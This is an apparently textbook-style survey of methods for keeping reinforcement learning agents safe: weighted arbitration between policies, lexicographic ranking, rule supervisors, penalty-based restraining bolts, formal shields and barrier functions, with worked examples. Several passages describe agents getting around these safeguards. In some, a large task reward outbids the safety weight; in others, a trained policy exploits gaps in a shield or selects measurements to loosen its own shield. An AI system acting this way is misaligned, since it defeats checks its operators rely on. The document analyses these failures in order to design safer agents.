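The part that picks between the two policies is a contextual bandit. This is a learning algorithm that repeatedly chooses from a few options, receives a reward for the one it chose, and learns which option pays best in which situation. Its only information about the game is the distance to the nearest scared ghost. After each step it receives this reward:

λ × (rule reward + γ × rule value of the next state) + (1 − λ) × (game reward + γ × game value of the next state)

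The rule reward is the one learned from the demonstrations. The two values estimate how well the safety policy and the task policy would each perform from the next state onwards, measured by their own rewards, so the bandit takes later consequences into account. It always uses the task policy when λ = 0 and the safety policy when λ = 1.

Noothigattu and colleagues trained the bandit at different values of the weight λ and tested each version over 100 games. Pac-Man ate many ghosts at weights up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22. An operator who raised the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 would see little improvement and might conclude that it hardly mattered, even though raising it slightly past 0.22 would have stopped Pac-Man from eating almost all of the ghosts.

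The abrupt change makes sense because every ghost has the same price. The researchers rescaled the learned rule reward to about the same overall size as the game reward, which makes eating a ghost cost roughly 930 points under the rule and earn 200 in the game. Ignoring later consequences, the two balance when

200 × (1 − λ) = 930 × λ

or at λ ≈ 0.18. The observed tipping point is a little higher, which isn't surprising for a calculation that leaves out everything after the ghost. Once the weight passes the balance point, eating is a bad deal for every ghost at once. If ghosts had widely different values, the change would probably be more gradual, with the cheap ones spared first.

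At moderate weights above the tipping point, the bandit learned to use the task policy while no ghost is scared, since Pac-Man can't break the rule then. When Pac-Man eats a capsule, the bandit switches to the safety policy until the ghosts recover. Because only one policy acts at a time, an observer can tell which one chose each move. Noothigattu and colleagues give this as their reason for combining policies instead of training a single policy on the sum of the two rewards.

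The pattern is only a modest discovery, because the researchers gave the bandit the exact measurement that separates situations where a violation is possible from those where it isn't. A household robot has no equivalent single number. The handover also happens after the task policy has eaten the capsule, which works because the safety policy can still avoid the slowed ghosts. In a car, a similar handover could come too late for the safety policy to get out of a situation the task policy had created.

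### How a large reward beats a fixed weight

A larger ghost bonus should have the same effect here as the doubled delivery reward had on the robot at the walkway. If the bonus rises to 400 points and the rule reward stays the same, the estimated balance point moves from 0.18 to 0.30, so a bandit with λ = 0.25, which spared the ghosts before, would now be expected to favour eating them. In general, if a ghost is worth G points, eating it comes out ahead when

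G > 930 × λ / (1 − λ)

The threshold is 620 points at λ = 0.4 and 8,370 at λ = 0.9. Raising the weight raises the threshold, but for any λ below 1, a large enough bonus still exceeds it. The bandit has learned to use the safety policy less, a failure called circumvention by arbitration, even though the policy has become no worse at avoiding ghosts.

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* separated the effect of weak penalties from that of poor detection by giving agents a perfect detector of immoral actions. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each such action left an average immorality score of 1.26. Subtracting 10 from the action's Q-value, which in the paper's words "effectively bans" it, left a score of 0.13. The penalties also differ in where they apply, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But the first result shows that perfect detection isn't enough if the penalty is too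 small to outweigh the reward for an immoral action.

The near-ban reduced completion only slightly, from 3.68% to 3.52%. That is encouraging, but agents that complete less than 4% of a game have seldom reached the difficult parts. Human experts' walkthroughs, which complete the games, have an average immorality score of 14.12. Some immoral actions may be necessary to make progress, and a more capable agent would encounter more of them and lose more progress by obeying the ban.

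Limits on the task values can prevent this kind of outbidding, as Balogh's proof about bounded values suggests. Rosenblatt's votes have such a limit, because no behaviour can vote higher than +1, however attractive its goal is. The MACHIAVELLI blend instead limits the task probability, which no Q-value can raise above 1, so at α = 0.5 the task policy can contribute at most 0.5 to an action's combined probability. But it can always contribute that much, and an agent that meets enough tempting scenes will eventually choose the harmful action.

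### The case for weights

Weights have practical advantages. An operator can try several values, plot points scored against violations, as Mujtaba and colleagues did, and then decide how much performance to give up. The choice is explicit, and changing α takes no retraining. For some robots, the weight doesn't need to be precise. Rosenblatt's system reached its goals and avoided obstacles whether its obstacle-avoidance weight was 0.75 or 0.9.

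However, anyone who can change the weight can also undo much of the training penalty's effect without retraining the agent. Mujtaba and colleagues deliberately steered the agent trained with the penalty towards harm, to show that their method could reverse earlier training if the values it instilled turned out to be wrong. At α = 0.8, the agent's killing score rose from 102 to 163, about the same as the original task policy's.

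Weights also avoid the deadlock that kept the strictly lexicographic delivery robot at the kerb, and nobody has to decide when two risks count as equal. This is especially useful when the safety scores are noisy. Under a strict ranking, the MACHIAVELLI classifiers' scores would determine every choice in which they differed, even if the difference was meaningless. The resulting agents would probably perform like those at α = 1.0, which also ignored the task policy and scored 11.9 points, against 11.98 for random play.

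## Lexicographic priority in reinforcement learning

An action that is harmless now can lead to a situation where harm is hard to avoid. Lexicographic reinforcement learning therefore ranks policies by their expected rewards over the whole future. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return in safety rewards and J₂ its expected return in task rewards. The method finds the policies with the highest J₁ and then, among those, chooses the one with the highest J₂. If each collision has a safety reward of −1, a policy whose route starts on an empty pavement but ends at a blind corner has a low J₁ from the first step.

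Skalse and colleagues turn this rule into a learning algorithm that keeps two sets of Q-values, one for safety and one for the task. In each state, the agent finds the highest safety Q-value, keeps every action within a tolerance τ of it, and takes the kept action with the highest task Q-value. It occasionally acts at random to keep learning. When it updates a task Q-value, it assumes that its later actions will also come from the kept set. Its task values therefore account for the safety ranking, whereas the blended agents in the MACHIAVELLI games had learned as if nothing would override them.

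### What the tolerance permits

The tolerance τ allows for small errors in the safety estimates. Suppose two routes are equally safe, with a true safety value of −0.1000, and the agent's estimates after many trials are −0.1003 and −0.0998. A strict ranking picks the second route even if it is five times as long. With τ = 0.001, the routes tie, and the agent takes the shorter one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy when the numbers of states and actions are finite, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and some standard conditions on rewards and learning rates hold. The tolerance τ must also be above zero but below the smallest gap between the Q-values of any two actions, which only makes sense if exact ties are excluded. They call this requirement "quite strong" because the gap can't in general be worked out in advance.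 Shrinking τ towards zero during training should help, but only if it shrinks more slowly than the estimates settle. Otherwise, the agent may keep treating one of two equally safe actions as worse.

For larger tolerances they prove a weaker result. In the long run, the policy's safety total falls short of the best possible by at most

τ / (1 − γ)

With τ = 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the shortfall can reach 1, the equivalent of one immediate collision, even though no single choice gives up more than 0.01. The losses add up because the agent can give up that much again at every step. Similarly, a shield that limits the risk of each decision can still permit a high total risk. The guarantee also covers only the top two objectives, so performance on a third could be arbitrarily bad.

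### Three test environments

Skalse and colleagues tested a Q-value version of their method and two versions that adjust the policy directly. They ran each one ten times in three simulated environments, alongside other methods that keep the safety cost under a preset limit.

The first environment, CartSafe, has a cart with a pole on it. The agent gets more reward the higher the pole is and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. The Q-value version learned a fairly safe policy and got about as much reward as ordinary agents with no safety constraint. The other two versions reduced the cost more but got less reward.

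GridNav is a large grid with a goal and some unsafe squares, in which the agent slips in a random direction on 10% of its moves. The Q-value version was the safest method, but it earned no reward. This may be partly because Skalse and colleagues set its tolerance at 5% of the best Q-value, so the tolerance is close to zero when the best available action has an expected cost close to zero. The two policy-adjusting versions earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the rival methods, so ranking safety above reward doesn't seem to be the only reason the Q-value version earned none.

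In the third environment, a car has to cross an intersection in dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 per collision. Every method collided about as often as an agent acting at random, yet the agents still learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues say their algorithms "fail gracefully" here by optimising the second objective when the first is too hard. That description is generous, because the car gets better at reaching its destination but no better at avoiding other cars. A builder who wants the car to stop in that case has to add a separate fallback policy.

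Unlike a preset limit, the method can be used without knowing beforehand how safe an agent can be in the environment. However, it doesn't make the agent safe during training, because the agent learns which actions are unsafe by trying them.

### Thresholds and the goal that never arrives

A builder who wants a looser ranking can choose between slack and a threshold. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference with a journey. Slack allows a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible one, while a threshold requires arrival within, say, 30 minutes. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning caps the Q-values of the more important objective:

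capped value = min(threshold, Q)

All actions at or above the threshold then tie, and the next objective decides between them.

A Q-value estimates only future reward or cost, so an algorithm that compares it with a safety threshold ignores damage already done. If a robot may do at most 10 units of damage per trip and has already done 8, it should have 2 left, but the algorithm still allows another 10. Tercan and Prabhu credit earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues with finding this failure, which affects any objective that accumulates over an episode, as most safety costs do.

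They also describe a failure of their own, in a maze where reaching the goal takes priority over avoiding bad tiles. Suppose the goal is worth 10, γ is 0.9, and the agent can get there in two steps through a bad tile or in four steps around it. The first step has a Q-value of 9 on the short route and 7.29 on the detour. If the threshold is 10, only the final step into the goal meets the threshold, so everywhere else the agent takes the shortest route and walks over the bad tile.

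Lowering the threshold to 7 makes the detour acceptable, but it also makes standing still acceptable. Waiting one step beside the goal has a value of 9, because the calculation assumes that the agent will enter the goal on the next step. On the next step, however, the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it can keep waiting forever. Slack has the same defect, because the detour requires a slack of at least 1.71 and a slack of 1 already lets the agent wait beside the goal.

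Ordinary Q-learning works because an agent that always takes the highest-valued action actually obtains that value. Here the agent may take a different action each time, so the values may describe a future that never happens. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that the thresholded method suits only problems that tolerate small local imperfections in the policy. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by keeping the tolerance very small, but Tercan and Prabhu point out that this restricts them to a nearly strict ranking.

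Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly. Their algorithm improves the first objective until it reaches its threshold, then improves the second using only changes that should not make the first worse. The method can solve two kinds of maze problem, but not reliably. Seven of ten training runs produced a policy with at least 90% success in a maze where the main cost built up along the way, and four of ten did so in a maze where the main aim was to reach the goal.

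### A supervisor that checks one move at a time

Another way to put safety first is to check each move against a list of rules just before the agent makes it. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, with the same Pac-Man game and ban on eating ghosts that earlier researchers had used for policy orchestration.

Their supervisor is a logic program that runs before the task policy. At each step it receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is scared, and the list of possible moves. It has one moral rule, that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, and other rules that define which moves count as eating. Since a ghost may move too, going north counts as eating if a scared ghost is in the cell to the north or next to it. A theorem prover works out which moves the rules forbid, the supervisor removes them, and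 the task policy takes the remaining move with the highest Q-value. If the rules forbid every move, the supervisor scores each move by the number of rules it obeys minus the number it breaks, and passes the highest-scoring moves to the task policy.

The researchers combined the supervisor with two task policies. One had learned to eat scared ghosts for points. The other could not tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it avoided them all. The table gives averages over 100 games for each combination.

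| Task policy | Rules | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost-eating | None | 87% | 1,503.5 | 1.70 |
| Ghost-eating | No ghosts | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0 |
| Ghost-avoiding | None | 88% | 1,189.4 | 0.05 |
| Ghost-avoiding | No ghosts | 89% | 1,193.4 | 0.03 |
| Ghost-eating | No blue ghosts | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 blue, 0.79 orange |
| Ghost-eating | No blue ghosts, no danger spots | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0 blue, 0.88 orange |

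In a hundred games, the supervisor stopped the ghost-eating policy from eating ghosts without making it lose more often. That is too few games to show that the supervisor will always prevent ghost-eating. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) reports averages of 0.02 and 0.04 ghosts eaten per game in later tests of the supervisor.

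Pac-Man still ate some ghosts, mostly ones that had trapped it. For example, Pac-Man might be in cell 4 of a corridor numbered from west to east, with scared ghosts in cells 1 and 6. The rule allows it to wait because the nearest ghost is two cells away. Pac-Man waits, and the ghosts move to cells 2 and 5. Waiting and going east are now forbidden because of the ghost in cell 5, and going west to cell 3 would put Pac-Man next to the ghost in cell 2. Every move now breaks the rule, although every earlier move obeyed it. If the forbidden moves score equally, the task policy chooses between them, and it has learned that eating a ghost is worth 200 points.

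A ranking over whole futures would count the chance of this trap against the moves that led to it, including eating the capsule that scared the ghosts. Applied strictly, it would rule out eating capsules if doing so added any risk of a trap. The supervisor also ranks compliance strictly above points, but it measures compliance one move ahead.

The rules themselves also do not cover the case where Pac-Man and a ghost enter a capsule's cell together. The ghost becomes scared and Pac-Man eats it in the same instant. No rule applies, because the ghost was not scared when the supervisor checked the move.

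The supervisor records each violation, so the researchers could identify four trouble spots in the maze and add a rule against entering them when a ghost was near. In the next 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts. Changing the rules this way requires no retraining, but the task policy also doesn't adapt to the new rules. In a later experiment, a rule kept Pac-Man out of the capsules' cells so that no ghost would ever become scared. Pac-Man ate no ghosts in 1,000 games but won only 13.9% of the games. One reason was that the task policy still favored moves through the forbidden cells. When the supervisor removed its best move, its second choice was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could stay there until a ghost caught it. This is the same deadlock that kept the post-shielded delivery robot at the kerb, even though this supervisor gives the task policy a list of permitted moves.

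### Training the rules into the agent

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* instead trains the agent to follow the rules. Its method, the normative restraining bolt, assigns each rule a fixed penalty and subtracts it from the reward whenever the agent breaks that rule. A formula in temporal logic, which can describe the order of events, defines what counts as a violation. A small state machine tracks each formula and passes its state to the agent, so the agent can learn rules that depend on the past, such as having to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.

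The method penalizes violations instead of rewarding compliance because an agent complies with most rules whenever they don't apply. If compliance were rewarded, the agent could earn more by making the game last longer.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler trained agents in a smaller maze with deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Without restraining bolts, the agents ate about 3.7 of the 4 ghosts available per game. With a penalty for eating ghosts, the average fell to 0.009 for DQN and 0.005 for PPO, and both won more games. These averages are lower than the supervisor's, even though the supervisor was tested in a larger maze, where ghosts were easier to avoid. The agents had learned to play under the ban, so they had an incentive to avoid corridors where they might get trapped.

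The best penalty found in the search was 1,637 points per ghost, about eight times the 200 points a ghost is worth. A penalty slightly above 200 should be enough to stop an agent from chasing ghosts. The larger penalty is probably needed to make the agent cautious, since it has to give up points and time to reduce the chance of an accidental violation.

Conflicting rules were harder. One pair required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points but also forbade eating ghosts. The first rule took priority, so the best compromise was to eat exactly one. PPO came close, averaging 1.03 ghosts and breaking the first rule in 3.6% of games. DQN broke it in 40.6% of games and won 18.1%. When the agents learned from images of the maze, training on these conflicting rules failed to produce good policies.

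Earlier work on restraining bolts set the penalties so as to enforce a strict ranking of the rules, with the task last. The 2026 paper argues against this because a self-driving car whose first rule is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, just as the strictly lexicographic delivery robot never leaves the kerb. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler instead train many policies with different penalties and choose the one with the highest value of

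task score + b × compliance with the lower rule + b² × compliance with the higher rule

where each term is scaled to its maximum. The number b acts as an exchange rate. At b = 10, one percentage point of compliance with the higher rule is worth ten points with the lower one. As b grows, the choice approaches a strict ranking.

They tried different values of b on two rules, the first requiring Pac-Man to eat a ghost early on and the second allowing him to eat only blue ones. Higher values slightly improved compliance with the first rule and made compliance with the second much worse, so a strict ranking would have added very little safety here and led to many more violations of the second rule. But how much compliance with the lower rule to give up depends on what the rules protect. If the higher rule is about killing people, even a marginal improvement may justify a large loss.

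### When a weight can replace a ranking

The restraining bolt gets its ranking from penalties, which are weights. This can work because a weight doesn't have to reproduce the order of every conceivable option. It only has to put the right policy first. If π* is the lexicographically best policy, the safety weight w must satisfy

w > (extra task value of the alternative) / (safety lost by choosing it)

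for every alternative that is less safe than π*. With a finite number of policies to compare, the largest of these ratios is finite, and any weight above it gives the same result as the strict ranking. For the delivery robot, the largest ratio is the aisle's, 8/0.02, which is why the robot waits at weights above 400.

With infinitely many options, there may be no finite weight that reproduces the strict ranking. Suppose a robot can choose any speed v from 0 to 1, with task value v and collision risk v². A strict ranking that puts safety first picks v = 0. The weighted score v − wv² is highest at v = 1/(2w) for w ≥ 1/2, so the robot still moves however large w is.

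*Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) builds a design method on the finite case. An algorithm combines an ethical reward with the agent's own reward, with a formal guarantee that behaving ethically is in the agent's best interest. In one test, a program that surveyed people during a game learned to ask its questions respectfully while still collecting information. The guarantee applies to the best policy in the environment, so it doesn't cover an agent that hasn't finished learning or has learned badly.

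To choose the weight, the designer has to know how much any unsafe policy could gain on the task and how little safety it would give up in return. The algorithm gets this information from the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. Computing the hull is computationally demanding. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler report that an earlier study needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory to find the weights for two rules in a fairly small environment. The weight also goes out of date when the task changes, as the delivery robot's did when its reward doubled.

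Searching for the weights by trial and error avoids the calculation but loses the guarantee. In the small environment from the earlier study, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler's search found different weights but the same policy, as expected if any sufficiently large weight works. The policy-adjusting algorithms of Skalse and colleagues also reduce to a weighted sum, but they change the weights during training, raising the weight on safety whenever the policy falls below the safety level it has already reached.

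The equivalence is less dependable once the ranking has a tolerance. Suppose the aisle is closed and the only other route is worth 4 with a collision risk of 0.10. If any risk up to 0.10 counts as safe enough, the robot takes this route, since cutting across is too risky and waiting earns nothing. No fixed weight w gives that result, because cutting across scores higher than the new route when w is below 50, and waiting scores higher when w is above 50. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) describes such policies as lying outside the convex hull, even though no other single policy is better on one objective without being worse on the other.

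They note that random mixtures of policies can fill these gaps. If the robot tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to cut across or wait, its average risk is also 0.10 and its average task value is 5, which is higher than the new route's. But they add that randomness may be ethically questionable where people need strong guarantees, and the people on the walkway would face a risk of 0.20 on each day the robot cut across.

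## A shield computed from a formal rule

A shield can rule out traps like the one that caught Pac-Man between two ghosts, because its designers work out in advance which situations can lead to a violation whatever the agent does afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the method for learning agents and illustrates it with a hot-water tank.

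### The water tank

The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows in through a valve, and people draw it off. The agent opens and closes the valve. Its task is to keep the heating bill low, and it has to learn how the bill depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

The designers first write these rules in temporal logic, where G means "at every moment" and X means "one second later":

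G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)

G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))

G((close and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))

According to the second line, if the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now. A program turns the formulas into a small state machine that tracks how long the valve has been in its current position.

The designers then build an abstract model of the tank. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, a closed one lets in nothing, and people draw off between 0 and 1 litre a second. The model leaves out probabilities and heating, but it has to include every way the water level can change.

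Safety is now treated as a game in which, each second, the environment picks any flows within those ranges and the agent picks a valve position. The agent loses if it breaks a rule. An algorithm finds the losing positions by working backwards, which is easy to do by hand in whole litres. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, the level can rise by 2, so the agent has already lost at 98 or 99. If it has to stay open for two, 96 and 97 are lost as well. Opening a closed valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, or up to 6 litres, so it is safe only at 93 or below. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds in which people may draw off 3 litres, so it is safe only at 4 or above. Alshiekh and colleagues get the same two limits from a game with 602 states.

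The remaining positions form the safe set. The shield allows every action that is certain to keep the agent inside it. Once the three seconds are up, that gives these rules:

| Valve now | Level in litres | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | Open only |
| Closed | 2 to 93 | Either |
| Closed | 94 to 99 | Stay closed only |
| Open | 1 to 3 | Stay open only |
| Open | 4 to 97 | Either |
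| Open | 98 to 99 | Close only |

For most levels, the task policy can look for the cheapest way to run the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to. Each blocked action could lead to a violation, no matter what the agent did next, in at least one environment that fits the model and everything observed so far.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

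A shield that offers a list of safe actions needs a learning algorithm that can accept the list, while a shield that corrects the chosen action works with any policy, including one that has finished training. The 2017 version replaces an unsafe action with the safe action the task policy ranks highest, or with an arbitrary safe action if the policy supplies no ranking. The designer also has to decide whether a refused proposal earns the agent a penalty or the reward from the replacement action. Either way, the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

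Alshiekh and colleagues report no direct comparison between shields that list the safe actions and shields that correct the agent's choice. Their most informative comparison is between versions of the correcting shield, in a grid world where a robot had to visit two areas while avoiding a moving opponent. The agent found the best route only when it proposed three ranked actions and received no penalty for refused ones. The other versions settled on worse routes. In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

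*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared a shield that gave the policy a list of safe actions throughout training with one that corrected a finished policy. In one test, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The car trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, against 11,371 for the car shielded only after training. Choosing the replacement actions more carefully only reduced the second figure to 10,768. This is good evidence for training with the shield on, but it doesn't show that lists work better than corrections, because the two shields were also active at different times.

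### What the guarantee covers

If the agent starts in the safe set, the shield stays on, and the environment does only what the model allows, then no sequence of actions that passes the shield can break the formal rule, and the shield always allows at least one action. This holds for any task policy, however capable, during and after training. A larger reward can't override the shield, although it could override a fixed weight.

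The guarantee no longer holds once the environment departs from the model. Alshiekh and colleagues count any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that match it. After such an observation, their shield permits every action. For example, if a burst pipe drained 5 litres in a second, the shield would no longer stop the agent from closing the valve at 2 litres.

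Builders can do better by adding a fallback policy. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests braking or landing when an agent is outside the safe set. The software described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) restricts the agent to the least risky actions when none is safe enough. These two fallbacks are sensible, but they don't restore the guarantee.

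### Sensors that show only part of the state

If the tank's gauge can be wrong by up to 2 litres, the tank may hold 95 when the gauge reads 93, and three seconds of inflow could bring it to 101. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) handles this uncertainty by tracking every state the agent could be in, given what it has done and observed. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of those states and leaves a safe action available after any observation that might follow. If the latest reading were the only information available, the agent could open the valve only at readings up to 91 and close it only at readings of 6 or more.

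Too much uncertainty can leave no safe action. If the gauge failed completely, a tank with a closed valve might hold 1 litre or 94, and neither opening the valve nor leaving it closed would be safe in both cases. The shield therefore has to keep the agent from becoming that uncertain. In one of the simulated tasks, an agent had to reach a goal without running into a moving robot. At one point the shield blocked two of the agent's moves, and the agent used a scan that narrowed down the possible states.

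The method needs a model of every transition that can occur, but not their probabilities. When the rule only lists states to avoid, extra transitions in the model make the shield more cautious, but a missing one can make it unsafe. Across six tasks, agents without a shield averaged 3,153 violations in 5,000 training episodes, and shielded agents had none. Switching the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes led to 1,867 violations, while phasing it out led to 27. Agents can evidently learn much, but not all, of the caution that the shield enforces.

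In these simulations the model matched the sensors. A real camera may miss a pedestrian, and if the model assumes it never misses one, the set of possible states won't include the pedestrian. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a shield can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

### Wrong probabilities

Where some risk is unavoidable, a shield computes the probability that each action will lead to failure within a certain number of steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It blocks the action if that probability exceeds the shield's limit.

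This calculation requires numbers that designers seldom have. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most shielding methods assume designers know the safety-relevant behaviour of the environment, and calls this a strong assumption.

Suppose the delivery robot's builder has records of 100 trips down the aisle, with 2 collisions. The estimated risk is 0.02, so a shield with a limit of 0.05 allows the aisle. But a 95% confidence interval for the true risk extends to about 0.07. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds the shield from the whole range of probabilities that fit the data and assumes the worst case. Such a shield would block the aisle. With 20 collisions in 1,000 trips, the upper end of the interval falls to about 0.03, and the shield would allow it.

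In the experiments, shields built from single estimates could exceed the risk limit, while shields built from ranges stayed within it and let the agents earn more reward as data accumulated. Since nobody wants to cause 20 collisions to collect data, the data will often have to come from a simulator, and the simulator's errors will carry over into the shield.

Brorholt and colleagues also rely on simulation, because the exact calculation is too slow for many physical systems. They divide the possible states into small cells, simulate each action from several points in each cell, and record where it leads. For a game of keeping a ball bouncing, their method took 19 minutes, compared with 41 hours for a rigorous one. With the resulting shield, a player choosing at random completed a million episodes without breaking the rule. An earlier shield with larger cells and fewer sample points had failed.

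The test used a random player because a trained one might have learned to play safely and so never challenged the shield. That is reasonable, but a random player doesn't look for gaps in the shield either. If a gap offers extra reward, a trained task policy may exploit it repeatedly. The test therefore provides less assurance than a proof that covers every policy.

### Small risks that add up

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows why a limit on each decision doesn't cap the total risk, even when every probability is right. In its example, an agent makes four choices in a row. Each time, action A is safe and action B has a 0.1 chance of disaster. The designers want the overall risk to stay at or below 0.1. The shield allows B at the first step because the agent could choose A from then on. At the second step the same reasoning applies, and the shield allows B again. An agent that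 picks B every time has a total risk of

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevent this by giving the shield a memory. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the overall limit, and each action divides that budget among its possible outcomes. A disaster uses up a budget of 1, and the average over the outcomes can't exceed what the agent has now. If v is the budget left after choosing B and surviving, then

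0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.1

so v must be 0, and the shield blocks B for the rest of the run. With a starting budget of 0.19, v would be 0.1, enough for one more B. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, within the model, every policy that passes this shield keeps to the overall limit and every policy that keeps to the limit can pass.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* favors not keeping such a record, partly because a shield that keeps one blocks actions over risks the agent has already survived. But a limit for a whole day has to count those risks, because the operator chose it in the morning, before anyone could tell how the first risky action would turn out.

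A budget can limit the delivery robot's accumulated risk by blocking most of its task. If each trip has a collision risk of 0.02 and the limit for the day is 0.05, the robot can make two trips, for a total risk of about 0.04. A third would bring the total to about 0.06, so the robot spends the rest of the day waiting.

Runs with no fixed end are harder still. *RECREG* gives each step its own allowance and proves that the overall limit holds if the allowances add up to no more than that limit and the backup policy could have kept to it from the start. Over an endless run, the allowances must therefore shrink towards zero. If they start at 0.025 and halve each time, the robot can use the aisle only on its first trip. *ProSh* (2025) tracks a budget without a known model, but its guarantees are approximate. It also measures expected discounted cost, so later harm counts for less.

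### Shields that adapt

A shield built for the worst case can loosen as the agent learns about its surroundings. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train that must stop before a certain point on a track of unknown slope. A train with speed v and braking rate b needs a distance of

v² / 2b

to stop. At 20 metres per second, if the steepest possible slope leaves a braking rate of only 0.5 metres per second squared, the train needs 400 metres. If measurements show that the slope is gentle enough to guarantee 0.8, it needs 250, and the shield can let the train accelerate closer to the stopping point.

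Each estimate has some chance of being wrong, so it uses up part of a safety budget for the whole run, typically a chance of error of about one in a million. When the budget is gone, the shield keeps its current bounds. The agent can learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must decide without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could keep only the most favourable ones and loosen its own shield, which Feng and colleagues call "*p*-hacking its way to unsafety".

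Neither the adaptive shield nor a fixed version without the estimates allowed any crashes in the experiments. The table gives the average reward for four of the tasks and the unshielded agent's crashes during training.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield | Crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
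| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

The adaptive shield recovers much of the reward lost with the fixed one. The robot at the river, for example, never learns to cross unless the shield can account for the bridge's location.

The guarantee still depends on the kind of model experts write down. The slope can be unknown, but experts have to supply the equations of motion, the size of the measurement noise and a limit on how sharply the slope changes. A shield that estimates only the slope doesn't protect against ice that weakens the brakes.

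### Harm that the rule leaves out

A shield can enforce its rule perfectly and still allow the harm that people wanted to prevent. The tank's rule requires only that the level stay above 0. If heating a few litres were cheapest, the task policy could keep the tank nearly empty all day, and nobody would have enough hot water for a bath. Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a shield on *Seaquest*, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing too early without any divers. The agent never broke either rule, but neither rule covered the objects that the submarine has to avoid or destroy.

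Rules of this kind forbid bad events, but they don't make an agent complete its task. In the task with the moving robot, an agent that chose randomly among the actions its shield allowed reached the goal only 8% of the time. A rule with a deadline can also forbid some failures to act. For example, a shield with the two-step deadline from Balogh's simulated world could stop the agent from wasting a step before replacing the poisoned water.

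Some harms come from a sequence of steps that are each harmless alone. A shield can prevent these if its rule describes the sequence. In another grid world, the rule allowed the robot to step on a bomb but not to stay there for more than two steps in a row. The rule's state machine counted the steps, so the shield could block the third. The valve's three-second rule works the same way.

Preventing a harmful sequence of actions is much harder when nobody has described the sequence. For example, the delivery robot might leave boxes in a corridor. Each box on its own leaves room to pass, and the robot never touches anyone, but after ten boxes people can't reach the fire exit. A task policy that gets more reward for dropping boxes close to the lift would do this every day, and the shield would never override it.

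The builder could add a rule that the exit must stay reachable, but then the model would have to include the boxes. With 20 places where a box might be, there are 2²⁰ possible arrangements, which multiplies the number of states in the model by about a million. Leaving out details makes a shield feasible to compute, but those details may be the ones that add up to harm. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

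Recent software by Pranger and Könighofer reduces the work but doesn't remove this limit. It lets programmers add a shield to standard reinforcement-learning code in a few lines. For a family of grid games, it also writes the model automatically, so the model matches the game by construction. In a game with slippery tiles beside lava, shielded agents had only a few violations, while unshielded ones kept falling in throughout training. Outside those games, users still have to write the model themselves, and the software lists every state individually, which restricts it to small problems. A real delivery robot has no game code to translate, so someone has to think of the blocked exit and include it in the model before a shield can prevent it.

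## Safety filters for moving robots

A shield for a discrete model checks each state separately. The position and speed of a car or robot arm can take infinitely many values, but its commands are numbers that a safety filter can adjust by degrees. One widely used filter relies on a control barrier function, written h, which is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the edge of that region and negative beyond it. The filter lets h fall only as fast as this rule permits:

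rate of change of h ≥ −αh

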